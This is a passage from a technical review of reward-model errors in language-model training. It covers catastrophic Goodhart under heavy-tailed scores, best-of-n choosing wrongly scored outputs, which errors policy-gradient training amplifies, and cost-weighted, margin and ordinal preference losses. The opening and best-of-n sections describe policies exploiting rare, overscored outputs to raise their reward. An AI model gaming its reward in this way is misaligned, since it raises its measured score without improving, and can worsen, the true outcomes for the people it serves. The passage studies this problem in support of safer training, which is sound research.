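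If true utility is light-tailed, a policy that barely diverges from the base has almost the same average utility. The score can therefore rise without limit while utility is no higher than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means only that optimisation fails to make the policy better than the base.

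Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, which may include harm. If the harm from the base policy's outputs is heavy-tailed, some policies with nearly zero KL divergence from the base policy cause arbitrarily large expected harm, so a small KL divergence does not limit expected harm.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case utility may grow too. They are more worried about developers who adjust β to hold the divergence near a target. A policy can then raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and offset the added divergence by lowering the quality of its ordinary outputs.

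Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose using the Rényi divergence instead of the KL divergence, because it penalises large increases in an output's probability much more strongly. For the three rows of the table, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5, 16.1 and 20.7, so it rises where the KL divergence falls. They prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the rise in average score for a family of tails that includes many heavier than exponential, though not power laws like the one in the table.

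This closes the loophole in Theorem 1, but it does little about moderately rare errors. Raising an output's probability from 0.1% to 1% increases the order-2 divergence by only 0.08. Neither divergence accounts for how harmful an output is, which risk-averse training is at least designed to do.

Best-of-n is less exposed to extreme tails than KL-penalised training, as Zhang and colleagues also show. It can multiply an output's probability by at most n, whereas KL-penalised training in the first row of the table multiplies the probability of scores above 1,000 by ten million. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites results that the two methods are asymptotically equivalent, but such results assume bounded rewards, and the methods differ when rewards are unbounded.

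Clipping the scores would prevent catastrophic Goodhart by bounding them, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can introduce a new error if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards may receive the same penalty for losing a large sum as for losing an enormous one. Similarly, clipping every loss at −1 could make a fatal dose count the same as a wrong date.

### Light tails and independent errors

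In theory, the result is better when tails are light. Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues states that if utility and error are light-tailed and independent of each other, and utility has no upper limit, then average utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

The effect of optimisation depends mostly on whether utility V and error X are independent. The optimal policy weights outputs by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). If V and X are independent, the first factor favours high utility regardless of the error. Suppose both are normal with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 for V and 2 for X. At β = 0.5, the average score rises by 10 and average utility by 2. Error accounts for the other four fifths of the gain in score, and weakening the penalty by lowering β increases both utility and error.

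It is hard to see why a reward model's errors would be independent of quality. A model may judge ordinary answers well and be erratic on strange ones. Kwa and colleagues show with a small example that it isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of utility. Let utility be normal with standard deviation 1. Outputs with utility between −1 and 1 get a normal error with standard deviation 2, and the rest get no error. A score above 6 must then come from an output of extraordinary quality or from a mediocre one with a large error, and the second is over a million times as likely. As the required score rises, the average utility of the outputs that reach it tends to 1, whereas with an independent normal error it would grow without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but high scores come mostly from outputs with utility just below 1, which need the smallest error to reach them.)

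Gui and colleagues obtain a worse result for best-of-n. If the error is normally distributed but its spread depends on true quality, then as n grows, the quality of the chosen output approaches the level where the spread is widest. If the spread is widest for the worst outputs, best-of-n eventually chooses those outputs and does worse than choosing at random. In one simulation where best-of-n failed, the reward model still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

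Recent reward models show signs of this pattern. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six of them to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had the higher average score in about 89% of these combinations, but incorrect answers often had the larger variance. If both kinds of score are normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and wrong answers, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

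n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong answers, with a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 7 samples if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, about 260 if it is 1.3, and about 270,000 if it is 1.2. A modest change in the spread of the reward model's scores for wrong answers can therefore determine whether a developer ever sees the failure. The formula is a leading-order approximation, but Yano and colleagues found that it matched simulated normal scores well.

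### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models that are now old: a small OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. Its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) were harder to classify, but random text poorly represents what a policy writes.

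They also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, while the chat model averaged 0.33. The chat model would produce that sequence with a probability of about e^(−1,340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.019 points. (The paper gives 0.026, but multiplying its own factors gives 0.019.) This sequence is too improbable under the chat model, and its score too low, to cause catastrophic Goodhart. The search covered very few of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so a better exploit may exist.

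Later work hasn't overturned this picture for ordinary prompts. Zhang and colleagues report that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on them, and they had to create heavy tails artificially for some of their experiments. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated the tails of scores separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses each, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. However, they rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum, which is a different property from the one in Theorem 1. In their experiments, true reward still rises at first and then typically falls as n grows to 1,024.

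The overall shape of the score distribution may matter less than which outputs get the highest scores. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, responses in the top eighth of scores were worse on average than a random response. One of the six involved a Starling-7B model, from a family whose scores had looked harmlessly normal on chat outputs. Choosing the program it scored highest out of 32, instead of a random one, lowered the share of correct answers by 16.5 percentage points.

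The spread of the top scores did worse than chance at predicting where a limit on n would help, with an AUC of 0.355, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.972. This result favours ranking accuracy, but the test only covered errors common enough to appear among 32 responses, and it counted every wrong program equally.

### Benign, harmful and beneficial errors

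These results concern the best policy under an objective, or the best of a large sample. Actual training starts from a particular policy and stops after a limited time, and many reward errors may not affect it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which errors do affect training.

They study policy gradient methods, the standard way to train a policy on scores. Each output y has a logit, a number that determines its probability: the probability is proportional to the exponential of the logit. The advantage A(y) is the output's score minus the policy's current average score. In the simplest case, where changing the logit of one output leaves the other logits alone, Proposition 1 says that

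rate of change of the logit of y = π(y) × A(y).

An output that scores below the average has a negative advantage, so it becomes less likely. If the reward model gives a poisonous recipe −0.2 instead of −1 and the average is 0, the recipe's probability still falls, so the error is usually harmless. Because of the factor π(y), outputs that the policy seldom produces have little influence on training, even when their scores are badly wrong.

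In real networks, outputs share parameters, so Proposition 1 has a second term that adds the influence of every other output, weighted by its similarity to y. A harmful output that resembles many good, high-scoring ones can become more likely along with them, even if the policy almost never produces it. This could happen with a prescription that has one zero too many.

Proposition 2 makes the point about rare outputs precise. It compares training on the flawed scores with training on the true rewards, from the same starting policy and for the same time T, which corresponds roughly to the number of steps times the learning rate. Let Δ be the largest error in any score and B the largest length of the vectors that represent outputs. If the wrongly scored outputs together start with a probability of at most

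2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T)),

then the two trained policies stay within a total variation distance of ε throughout. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outputs.

With B = 1, a maximum score error Δ = 2 and a tolerance ε = 0.01, the starting probability of the wrongly scored outputs must be below about 4.5 in ten million for T = 1 and about 2 in a hundred billion for T = 2. The bad output in the best-of-n example has a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is far above both limits.

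The condition is sufficient, but it can be much stricter than necessary. Suppose the bad output scores 1, a great many others score −1, and the logits don't affect one another. While the bad output's probability p is small, it grows at a rate of about 2p². It therefore becomes common only after about 1/(2p₀) units of time, where p₀ is its starting probability. An output that starts at 0.001 has barely changed by T = 1 and needs about 500 units to become common. One that starts at 4.5 in ten million needs about 1.1 million.

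This protection is temporary. Shang and colleagues prove in the full version of their Theorem 1 that, under certain conditions, a rare output with the highest training score comes to dominate the policy's outputs after a time of order 1/p. Their proof assumes the output deserves its score, but training depends only on the score, so the same result holds for an output that doesn't deserve it. Best-of-n also needs about 1/p samples before it usually returns such an output.

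A total variation distance of 0.01 is also weak reassurance when stakes are high. It allows the policy trained on flawed scores to produce catastrophic outputs up to one percentage point more often than the other policy. With true rewards between −1 and 1, that changes the average reward by at most 0.02. But if a catastrophe counts as 10,000 units of harm, as a critical error did in the earlier examples, it adds up to 100 units to the expected harm per decision. Keeping the addition to 0.01 requires ε to be one in a million, which lowers the permitted starting probability for T = 1 to about 4.5 in a hundred billion. The actual change may be far smaller than one percentage point, because the wrongly scored outputs stay rare throughout the proof, but the stated guarantee only limits it to that amount.

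Some reward errors even help, because training on the true reward can stall at a mediocre output. Suppose a policy starts with a 0.1% probability of producing the best output, which has a true reward of 1, a 93% probability of producing a mediocre one with a reward of 0.8, and a 6.9% probability of producing any other output, all with a reward of −1. The average reward is then about 0.68. The best output has the larger advantage, 0.32 against 0.12, but the mediocre output's logit grows over 350 times as fast because the policy produces it so much more often. The policy therefore concentrates on the mediocre output, and learning nearly stops once almost all its outputs are the same.

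If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the policy moves directly towards the best one. Shang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best output is rare enough at the start. For the rewards in this example, the theorem's conditions require the best output to start with a probability below about one in a million, although their simulations of the same three rewards directly show the delay that the error avoids.

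People may overlook the harm from the reverse error. If a bad output gets a mediocre score and is common at the start, the policy can stall on it even though a better output has the top score. Shang and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained a small Qwen model to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting a response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Giving full credit for satisfying both, and none otherwise, could work better.

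In this theory, an error is harmful if it slows or reverses the growth of average true reward. Shang and colleagues base a harm-aware version of ranking accuracy on the same idea. An error that made average true reward grow faster would count as beneficial even if it made the policy less cautious about a rare medical emergency, as long as the emergency had little weight in the average.

### Why both theories can be right

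Kwa and colleagues prove that a rare error can make a KL penalty useless, while Shang and colleagues prove that an error hardly matters if it is rare enough. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions.

| | Kwa and colleagues, Theorems 1 and 3 | Shang and colleagues, Proposition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Unbounded and heavy-tailed | Between −1 and 1 |
| Policies considered | Any policy close to the base in KL divergence | Those that training reaches from a given start in time T |
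| Penalty for drift | KL divergence | None |
| Conclusion | A policy with a huge score and tiny divergence exists | Training on flawed scores and training on true rewards give similar policies |

The range of scores accounts for much of the difference. Training on scores 100,000 times as large moves the policy 100,000 times as fast. To apply Proposition 2 to scores of that size, we must divide them by 100,000 and count each unit of training time as 100,000 units. For B = 1 and Δ = 2, the permitted starting probability is then 0.01 × e^(−1,000,000), which excludes practically every output a language model could produce. A rare output can dominate from the start of training if its undeserved score is enormous, though it has little influence early on if that score is modest.

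Proposition 2 also assumes a single prompt and exact gradients, which include a contribution from every possible output. Real training learns from samples. In ten million samples for a prompt, an output with a probability of 4.5 in ten million would appear only four or five times on average. Training might miss the error altogether, or it might strongly reinforce the output after a chance draw, and the proposition doesn't cover the second case.

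## Can the cost of mistakes be built into the loss?

Researchers have long studied classification where some mistakes are worse than others, which they call cost-sensitive learning. A developer assigns a cost to each kind of mistake, then looks for the decisions with the lowest expected cost, which may not be the ones with the fewest errors. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the rule for choosing these decisions when there are two classes.

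Suppose a case is harmful with probability q. Treating a harmless case as harmful is a false alarm, and treating a harmful case as harmless is a miss. Treating the case as harmful has an expected cost of (1 − q) × c(false alarm), and treating it as harmless has an expected cost of q × c(miss). It is therefore better to treat the case as harmful when

q ≥ c(false alarm) / (c(false alarm) + c(miss)).

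When the two errors have equal costs, the threshold is one half, as in an ordinary classifier. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9,999, the threshold is 1 in 10,000. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction even though it is most likely legitimate.

Each cost in the rule is the extra cost of a wrong decision over the right one in the same case. Elkan shows how easy it is to set these costs inconsistently, using a well-known dataset of German loan applicants. Its cost table assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 to correct decisions. A bank that makes each of the four possible decisions once loses 4 units, while a bank that lends to four reliable customers gains 4, a difference of 8. The table gives a difference of 6 because it measures costs for the two kinds of customer from different baselines.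 It still yields the correct threshold, but total costs for different groups of customers are not comparable.

### Weights or thresholds

A developer can account for the cost of mistakes during training, by giving more weight to examples where mistakes are worse, or afterwards, by moving the threshold of an ordinary classifier. Elkan proves how the weights and the threshold correspond. Multiplying the number (or weight) of harmless examples by t/(1 − t) makes a classifier with a threshold of one half behave as if its threshold were t. For a threshold of 1 in 10,000, each harmless example gets 1/9,999 of the weight of a harmful one.

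Zadrozny, Langford and Abe generalised the weighting approach in 2003 to costs that differ from one example to the next. Their result rests on an identity:

expected cost = (average cost per case) × (error rate after weighting each case by its cost).

In the earlier example of Models A and B, an error does a harm of 1 in each of the 9,990 routine comparisons and 10,000 in each of the 10 critical ones. Weighting each comparison by this harm gives a total weight of 109,990. Model A's weighted error rate is 500/109,990, or 0.5%, and Model B's is 20,098/109,990, or 18%, so weighting reverses their order under ranking accuracy. The weighted error rate also doesn't need to be as low as the unweighted one to guarantee the same expected harm. The average weight is 11, so a weighted error rate of one in 1,100 keeps the expected harm at 0.01 per decision, whereas the unweighted rate had to be one in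 a million.

However, ten comparisons now carry 91% of the weight. The effective sample size falls from 10,000 to about 12 by a standard measure, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. Zadrozny and colleagues proposed applying weights by sampling, so that each example stays in the training set with a probability proportional to its weight. Here that would keep all ten critical comparisons and, on average, one routine comparison. They repeated the draw many times and combined the resulting models, which uses more of the routine data but adds no new critical comparisons.

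For classifiers that output probabilities, one can see exactly what the weights do. Let harmful examples have weight w₁ and harmless ones w₀ in the usual logarithmic loss. As Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows, the output that minimises the weighted loss for a case with true probability q is

s(q) = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q)).

With weights of 9,999 on harmful cases and 1 on harmless ones, a case that is harmful with probability 1 in 10,000 gets an output of 0.5, and a case with a probability of 1% gets 0.99. The outputs are no longer calibrated, but comparing them with 0.5 leads to the same decisions as comparing the calibrated probability q with 1 in 10,000. The two approaches therefore agree if the weights match the costs and both training runs extract the same information from the data.

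The second condition can fail. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, where a miss was taken to be 99 times as costly as a false alarm. They trained one version with 99-to-1 weights and another without weights, then transformed the second version's probabilities to account for the costs. The version trained without weights had a lower weighted loss on test images at every stage of training and in all five runs. Training without weights also did better in a second experiment, with a transformer network on everyday images. A network that perfectly minimised the weighted loss could not have done worse, so the weights must have made the network learn less well.

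Autor and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between choosing and learning. Weights correctly push the outputs towards "pneumonia", but if a 50% case already gets an output of 0.99, the loss hardly falls when the network learns to tell 50% cases from 90% ones. Gans's formulas allow a rough calculation. Weighting multiplies the benefit of telling apart cases with probabilities close to q by

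w₁w₀ / (w₀ + q(w₁ − w₀)).

With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, this factor is one half at q = 1% and one fiftieth at q = 50%. With weights of 99 and 1, it is 50 at q = 1% and about 2 at q = 50%. Both pairs of weights have the same ratio, so the ratio alone doesn't determine whether weighting weakens learning. That also depends on how large the weights are relative to other influences on training, such as penalties on large parameters.

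Gans proves that training without costs and applying them afterwards is at least as good for every decision problem as building them into the loss, provided that weighting lowers the value of additional information. For the weighted logarithmic loss, that condition is guaranteed only if neither weight exceeds 1. Otherwise it has to be checked, and weighting might even improve learning. Gans also notes that building the costs into the model may be better if the people who use the probabilities are unlikely to apply the right threshold. Applying costs afterwards also lets a developer change them without retraining.

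These results favour the threshold, but it is harder to apply to reward models. Standard policy training increases the average score without comparing a probability with a threshold, so a developer would have to add that step. The threshold also requires the probability that an output is harmful, but a Bradley-Terry model estimates the probability that a judge prefers one output to another. Applying costs afterwards therefore requires a separate, calibrated model of harm, accurate enough to distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from a risk of 1 in 1,000.

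### Weighted pairs

Most attempts to make preference training sensitive to stakes have changed the loss instead. The simplest change multiplies a pair's Bradley-Terry loss by a weight w. If a share p of judges prefers the first output and g is again the first output's score minus the second's, the slope of the average loss becomes w × (σ(g) − p), which is still zero at g = ln(p/(1 − p)). At 90% agreement, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.20 whether the weight is 1 or 10,000. A model with enough flexibility and data to fit every pair would end up with the same scores as before. This is because the harm from misranking a pair, if it is the same in both directions, doesn't affect which ranking is best.

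Weights matter when the model can't fit every pair. Suppose a reward model can see only which of two answers is longer, so it must give every pair the same reward gap between the longer and shorter answers. Of every 100 pairs, 99 are routine, and 90% of judges prefer the longer answer in each. The other pair is critical, and 90% prefer the shorter answer. Without weights, the best gap is 2.11 in favour of the longer answer. A weight of 99 on the critical pair reduces the gap to zero, and a weight of 10,000 makes it 2.11 in favour of the shorter answer. The model then ranks the critical pair correctly and misranks all 99 routine ones, which is the right trade if the weight reflects the harm.

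Limited training has a similar effect, because a weight increases a pair's influence on every update. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example with two pairs. The model assigns a 50% probability to the correct choice in a pair whose options differ greatly in value, and 8% in a pair whose options are almost equally good. The slopes of the loss are −0.5 and −0.92, so the pair with almost equal options has nearly twice the influence. The paper therefore weights each pair by a function of the difference in value. That difference can be computed for the paper's optimisation problems, but not for medical answers.

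The weights developers use in practice are small. HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators state how much better one answer is than another, came with a scheme that weights pairs 1, 2 or 3. *AgentHER* (2026), which trains language-model agents on relabelled attempts at tasks, uses severity weights between 0.3 and 1. If one pair in 1,000 is critical, tripling its weight raises its share of the total weight from 0.1% to 0.3%.

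A weight does change the best gap if it depends on which way a judge voted. Suppose 60% of judges call the first answer slightly better, with weight 1, and 40% call the second significantly better, with weight 3. The weighted votes are 0.6 to 1.2, so the best gap changes from 0.41 in favour of the first answer to 0.69 in favour of the second. This can help when a minority of judges notices a danger the rest missed, but it also gives more influence to judges who use strong words.

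### Margins, soft labels and ordinal levels

Meta's Llama 2 models introduced a margin m that depends on the judge's rating. The loss for a pair becomes

−ln σ(g − m),

where Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better". Suppose every judge, whichever output they prefer, calls it significantly better. The average loss is then

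p · ln(1 + e^(m−g)) + (1 − p) · ln(1 + e^(m+g)),

and setting its slope to zero gives

p / (1 + e^(g−m)) = (1 − p) / (1 + e^(−g−m)).

For p = 0.9 and m = 3, the best gap g is 5.08, compared with 2.20 without a margin. For p = 0.6 and the same margin, the best gap is 2.32, compared with 0.41. If judges split evenly, the best gap is still zero.

A margin therefore changes the scores even in a model that can fit everything. This is useful when the policy has to trade a gain on one prompt against a loss on another, because that trade-off depends on the sizes of the gaps. But it also makes the scores miscalibrated, since a gap of 5.08 corresponds to 99.4% agreement and only 90% of the judges agreed. A margin of 3 is also tiny compared with the gap of about 46,000 needed to score a poisonous recipe in proportion to a misplaced comma. A margin could be that large, but scores of that size would bring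 back the optimisation problems that arise when scores have no effective limit.

Soft labels work in the opposite direction. Instead of treating the judge's choice as certain, the loss treats it as correct with probability s:

−s · ln σ(g) − (1 − s) · ln σ(−g).

For a single label, the best gap is ln(s/(1 − s)). One published scheme sets s to 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for the four ratings, which gives target gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The gap for the strongest rating is therefore less than five times the gap for the weakest. Raising s doesn't help much, because the gap grows only with the logarithm of s/(1 − s), the same limitation as in plain Bradley-Terry.

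*Beyond Binary Preferences*, which criticises all three methods for relying on hand-picked numbers, uses ordinal regression. It divides the line of possible score gaps into intervals, one for each rating from "much worse" to "much better", and learns the boundaries from the data. If a rating covers gaps between boundaries a and b, its probability is

σ(b − g) − σ(a − g),

which is greatest when g lies halfway between a and b. A rating that covers gaps from 1 to 3 therefore pulls the score gap towards 2. The highest rating has no upper boundary, and its probability is σ(g − a). The resulting loss is −ln σ(g − a), which is the margin loss with a learned margin.

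At 90% agreement, when every judge uses the highest rating, the losses compare as follows.

| Loss | Best score gap |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 2.20 |
| Weight of 3 | 2.20 |
| Margin of 3 | 5.08 |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 1.82 |
| Ordinal, with outer boundaries at −3 and 3 | 5.08 |

Learning the boundaries removes some guesswork, but the learned boundaries are the ones that best predict how annotators use the rating scale. Annotators can rate both a rambling essay and a response that recommends a lethal dose as "significantly worse" than the alternative, so both fall in the same open-ended top level. Annotators would need a scale of harm to distinguish them, and the developer would still have to decide how heavily to penalize mistakes at each level.

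### How the losses compare in practice

*Beyond Binary Preferences* trained three language models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on two versions of the HelpSteer data for eight epochs (passes through the data) and tested them on RewardBench. The table averages its published results over the six combinations of model and dataset. The ordinal row is for the version with boundaries symmetric around zero.

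| Loss | Average accuracy | Accuracy on safety pairs | Best of the four overall | Best of the four on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 76.7% | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Scaled by weight | 76.8% | 76.8% | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 69.9% | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Ordinal | 78.5% | 77.0% | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The ordinal loss has a modest lead overall, but it is practically level with margins and weights on safety pairs. Results for a single loss also vary widely. Margins reached 88.5% on safety with one combination and 64.3% with another. These figures measure ranking accuracy, so they don't show which loss would cause the least harm.

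The main comparison leaves out the plain Bradley-Terry loss. In a separate analysis with one of the models, switching from plain Bradley-Terry to the ordinal loss cut errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282 and produced the large fall in average error margin described earlier. Part of the fall in margin may come from the scale of the scores. Multiplying all scores by ten makes every error margin ten times as large without changing any ranking, and the ordinal method includes a penalty that keeps its boundaries, and so probably its scores, from growing.

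Another test compared building information into training with adding it later. The researchers froze the scores of models trained with margins, weights or soft labels, then fitted ordinal boundaries to them. On 448 test pairs, the best of these models was off by 1.73 rating levels on average, while the model trained with the ordinal loss from the start was off by 1.06. This seems to contradict the X-ray experiment, but the frozen models had already trained on altered losses, so the result is weak evidence about adding the information to a plain, calibrated model.

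Ranking accuracy is a poor test of whether a model has learned how strong a preference is. When the researchers shifted strength ratings in the training data by one level, accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when they shifted every rating. Accuracy with clean data was 84.3%. They present this as robustness, which it is, but it also means that a model can score well after training on incorrect strength ratings.

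*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies the ordinal scale to individual answers instead of pairs. Its reward model gives each answer a probability for every rating, and training raises the probability that the preferred answer is rated higher than the rejected one. In principle, this suits the cost-based approach. Suppose one answer has a 99% chance of a rating of 8 and a 1% chance of a rating of 1, and another is certain to get a 6. A single score would probably favour the first answer, but if a developer assigns a cost of 10,000 to a rating of 1, the 1% chance of that rating carries an expected cost of 100.

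Preference labels alone don't make these probabilities trustworthy. The paper proves that its training objective keeps pushing preferred answers towards the highest rating and rejected ones towards the lowest, however good or bad they are. To counter this, it adds labels that rate answers as good, normal or bad, and trains the model to place its probability in the matching part of the scale. Across four model sizes, the extra labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, while accuracy on RewardBench fell by 0.2 to 2.4 points. These benchmarks only test ranking, so they don't measure whether answers given a 1% chance of being bad are bad 1% of the time.

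### Stronger labels for safety

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) base the strength of each preference label on whether the behaviour is safe. They test this in a racing game where a car should cover as much track as possible without driving onto the grass. A person compares two short clips and first says whether each one is safe. If only one clip is safe, it gets a label of 1. If both are safe, the person picks the better one, which gets a label of 0.75. If both are unsafe, the label is 0.5.

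The researchers trained one reward model on 500 such comparisons and another on ordinary ones, in which every preferred clip got a label of 1. Over ten drives each, the car trained with safety labels spent significantly less time on the grass (p = 0.02) but also covered less track (p = 0.006). It slowed down for bends the other car took too fast. The safety questions added about half a second to the seven or eight seconds each comparison took. The significance tests compared the best model of each kind, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

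Kazantzidis and colleagues offer a proof, based on the slope of the loss, that these labels prioritise safety. When a model gives two clips even odds, the slope is 0.5 for a safety comparison (label 1) and 0.25 for an ordinary one (label 0.75), so the safety comparison has twice the effect. But this holds only near even odds. If the model already gives the better clip a probability of 0.9, a safety comparison raises that probability with a slope of 0.1, while an ordinary one lowers it with a slope of 0.15.

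The target gaps probably explain more. A label of 0.75 sets a target gap of ln 3, or 1.1, between the two scores. A label of 1 has no finite target, so training on safety comparisons keeps widening the gap. This would also explain why small label changes mattered so much in a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars. Lowering the labels for potholes and collisions from 1 to 0.98 almost eliminated driving on the grass, but the car hit more potholes and more cars. The change replaced an unlimited target gap with one of ln 49, or 3.9.

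The hazards also interacted. When only the label for collisions fell to 0.98, the car hit more potholes as well, because collisions pushed it into them. Setting each label by the severity of its hazard can therefore produce unexpected results.

Labels that carry more weight also do more damage when they are wrong. The safety-labelled model still performed well when the researchers corrupted 60% of the comparisons between safe clips, but it failed once more than 15% of the comparisons involving danger were wrong. When two annotators answered the same comparisons, they disagreed on only 2% of those involving danger and 23% of the rest, which left a comfortable margin for error in this game. The margin would be much smaller in a field like psychiatry, where the three experts described earlier disagreed most about the most dangerous answers.

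The experiment doesn't test rare errors, either. The person who played the game to produce the clips visited unsafe states on purpose, and at least 325 of the 600 comparisons included an unsafe state. If only one comparison in 1,000 had included one, there might have been too few examples for a stronger label to make a difference.

### Do the weights last?

Even well-chosen weights may have no lasting effect on a large neural network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs, weighting either class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, there was no clear relationship between the weights and that number. Networks with 17 different weightings agreed on the label of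 a test image 82% of the time on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%). The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases.

These networks could classify every training example correctly, so they never had to misclassify one example to get another right. Penalising large parameters restored some of the effect of the weights, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

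*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains theoretically why weights can lose their influence. Once a network separates its training data, it can always reduce the loss further by making its scores larger, so the scores grow without limit. The loss on a correctly ranked pair then behaves like w × e^(−g), where w is the pair's weight and g is the gap between its scores, so the pairs with the smallest gaps dominate the total. Training eventually approaches the solution that makes the smallest gap as large as possible relative to the size of the parameters. The weights affect only how quickly training approaches this solution, which depends on where the examples lie. If the model can't separate some of the data, the weights still influence how it fits that part.

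A simplified calculation shows how slow the fading is. If a pair's gap starts at zero and changes independently of all other pairs, training on the loss w × e^(−g) for time t produces a gap of ln(1 + wt).

| Training time t | Gap with weight 1 | Gap with weight 10,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 2.0 |
| 100,000,000 | 18.4 | 27.6 | 1.5 |

The weighted pair's gap stays larger by 9.2, the logarithm of the pair's weight, but both gaps keep growing, so the difference shrinks relative to them. The bound that Xu and colleagues prove for linear models also shrinks slowly, as 1/ln t. So the theory doesn't rule out a large effect from weights in a training run of ordinary length.

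The effect of a margin fades in the same way. For large gaps, −ln σ(g − m) is close to e^m × e^(−g), so a margin of 3 acts like a weight of about 20. The effect of soft labels doesn't fade, because any label below 1 sets a finite target gap, which the network reaches and keeps. The gap can also be rescaled inside the loss. If the loss for critical pairs uses g/5 in place of g, their gaps end up five times as large as those of other pairs in the same simplified calculation, however long training lasts. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) reviews this literature and describes a loss of this type, the vector-scaling loss, as a way to overcome the fading. It also notes that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones.

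It is uncertain whether the effect of weights fades in reward models. With only one label per pair, a large network could probably fit nearly all its training data, including the mistaken labels, which would meet the conditions for fading. But developers often stop after a few epochs, long before the 1,000 that Byrd and Lipton used, and early stopping preserves the effect of weights. The comparisons in *Beyond Binary Preferences* don't show whether the effect fades, since they report accuracy after training and compare the weighted loss with other modified losses. A direct test would be to train the same reward model with and without weights on critical pairs and compare the two versions on new critical pairs after each epoch.

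Developers could also avoid the conditions for fading by retraining only the last layer of a finished reward model. *Thumb on the Scale* studies this kind of retraining for classifiers when there are more examples than adjustable parameters and the model can't separate the data. The weights then change the solution itself, as they did for the invented model whose only input was the length of an answer. But the last layer can only recombine features the network has already learned, so no weight will help if those features don't distinguish a safe dose from a lethal one.

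## What can be done when the costs are uncertain?

Weights, margins and thresholds all require someone to state how much worse one mistake is than another. Developers seldom know this, and the usual estimates can be wrong by large factors.

### Where costs could come from

Severity grades take little extra work to collect, because annotators can assign them while they compare answers. The dataset for *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a method for training models that handle both images and text, sorts answers by level of harm. Grades show which answers are worse, but not by how much. Suppose annotators grade harm from 0 to 3. If a developer uses the grades themselves as costs, three answers of grade 1 are as bad as one of grade 3. If each grade counts ten times as much as the one below it, it takes 100 answers of grade 1 to match one of grade 3. The developer can't tell from the annotations which scale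 is better.

A hospital could estimate the cost of a wrong dose from past cases, but the estimate is unreliable when a few cases account for most of the harm. If one wrong dose in 1,000 does damage of 1 million and every other does damage of 100, the average is about 1,100. A file of 100 past cases has a 90% chance of containing none of the disasters, and its average is then 100, about one-eleventh of the true average. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people what they would pay to avoid an error. This method doesn't depend on past cases, but the answers depend on people's incomes and on the consequences they can foresee.

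Annotators can also give reasons for rejecting an answer, which helps separate safety problems ("the dose is wrong") from matters of style ("too long"). But an annotator who doesn't know that two drugs interact can't give the interaction as a reason, and will probably mention the tone or the length instead.

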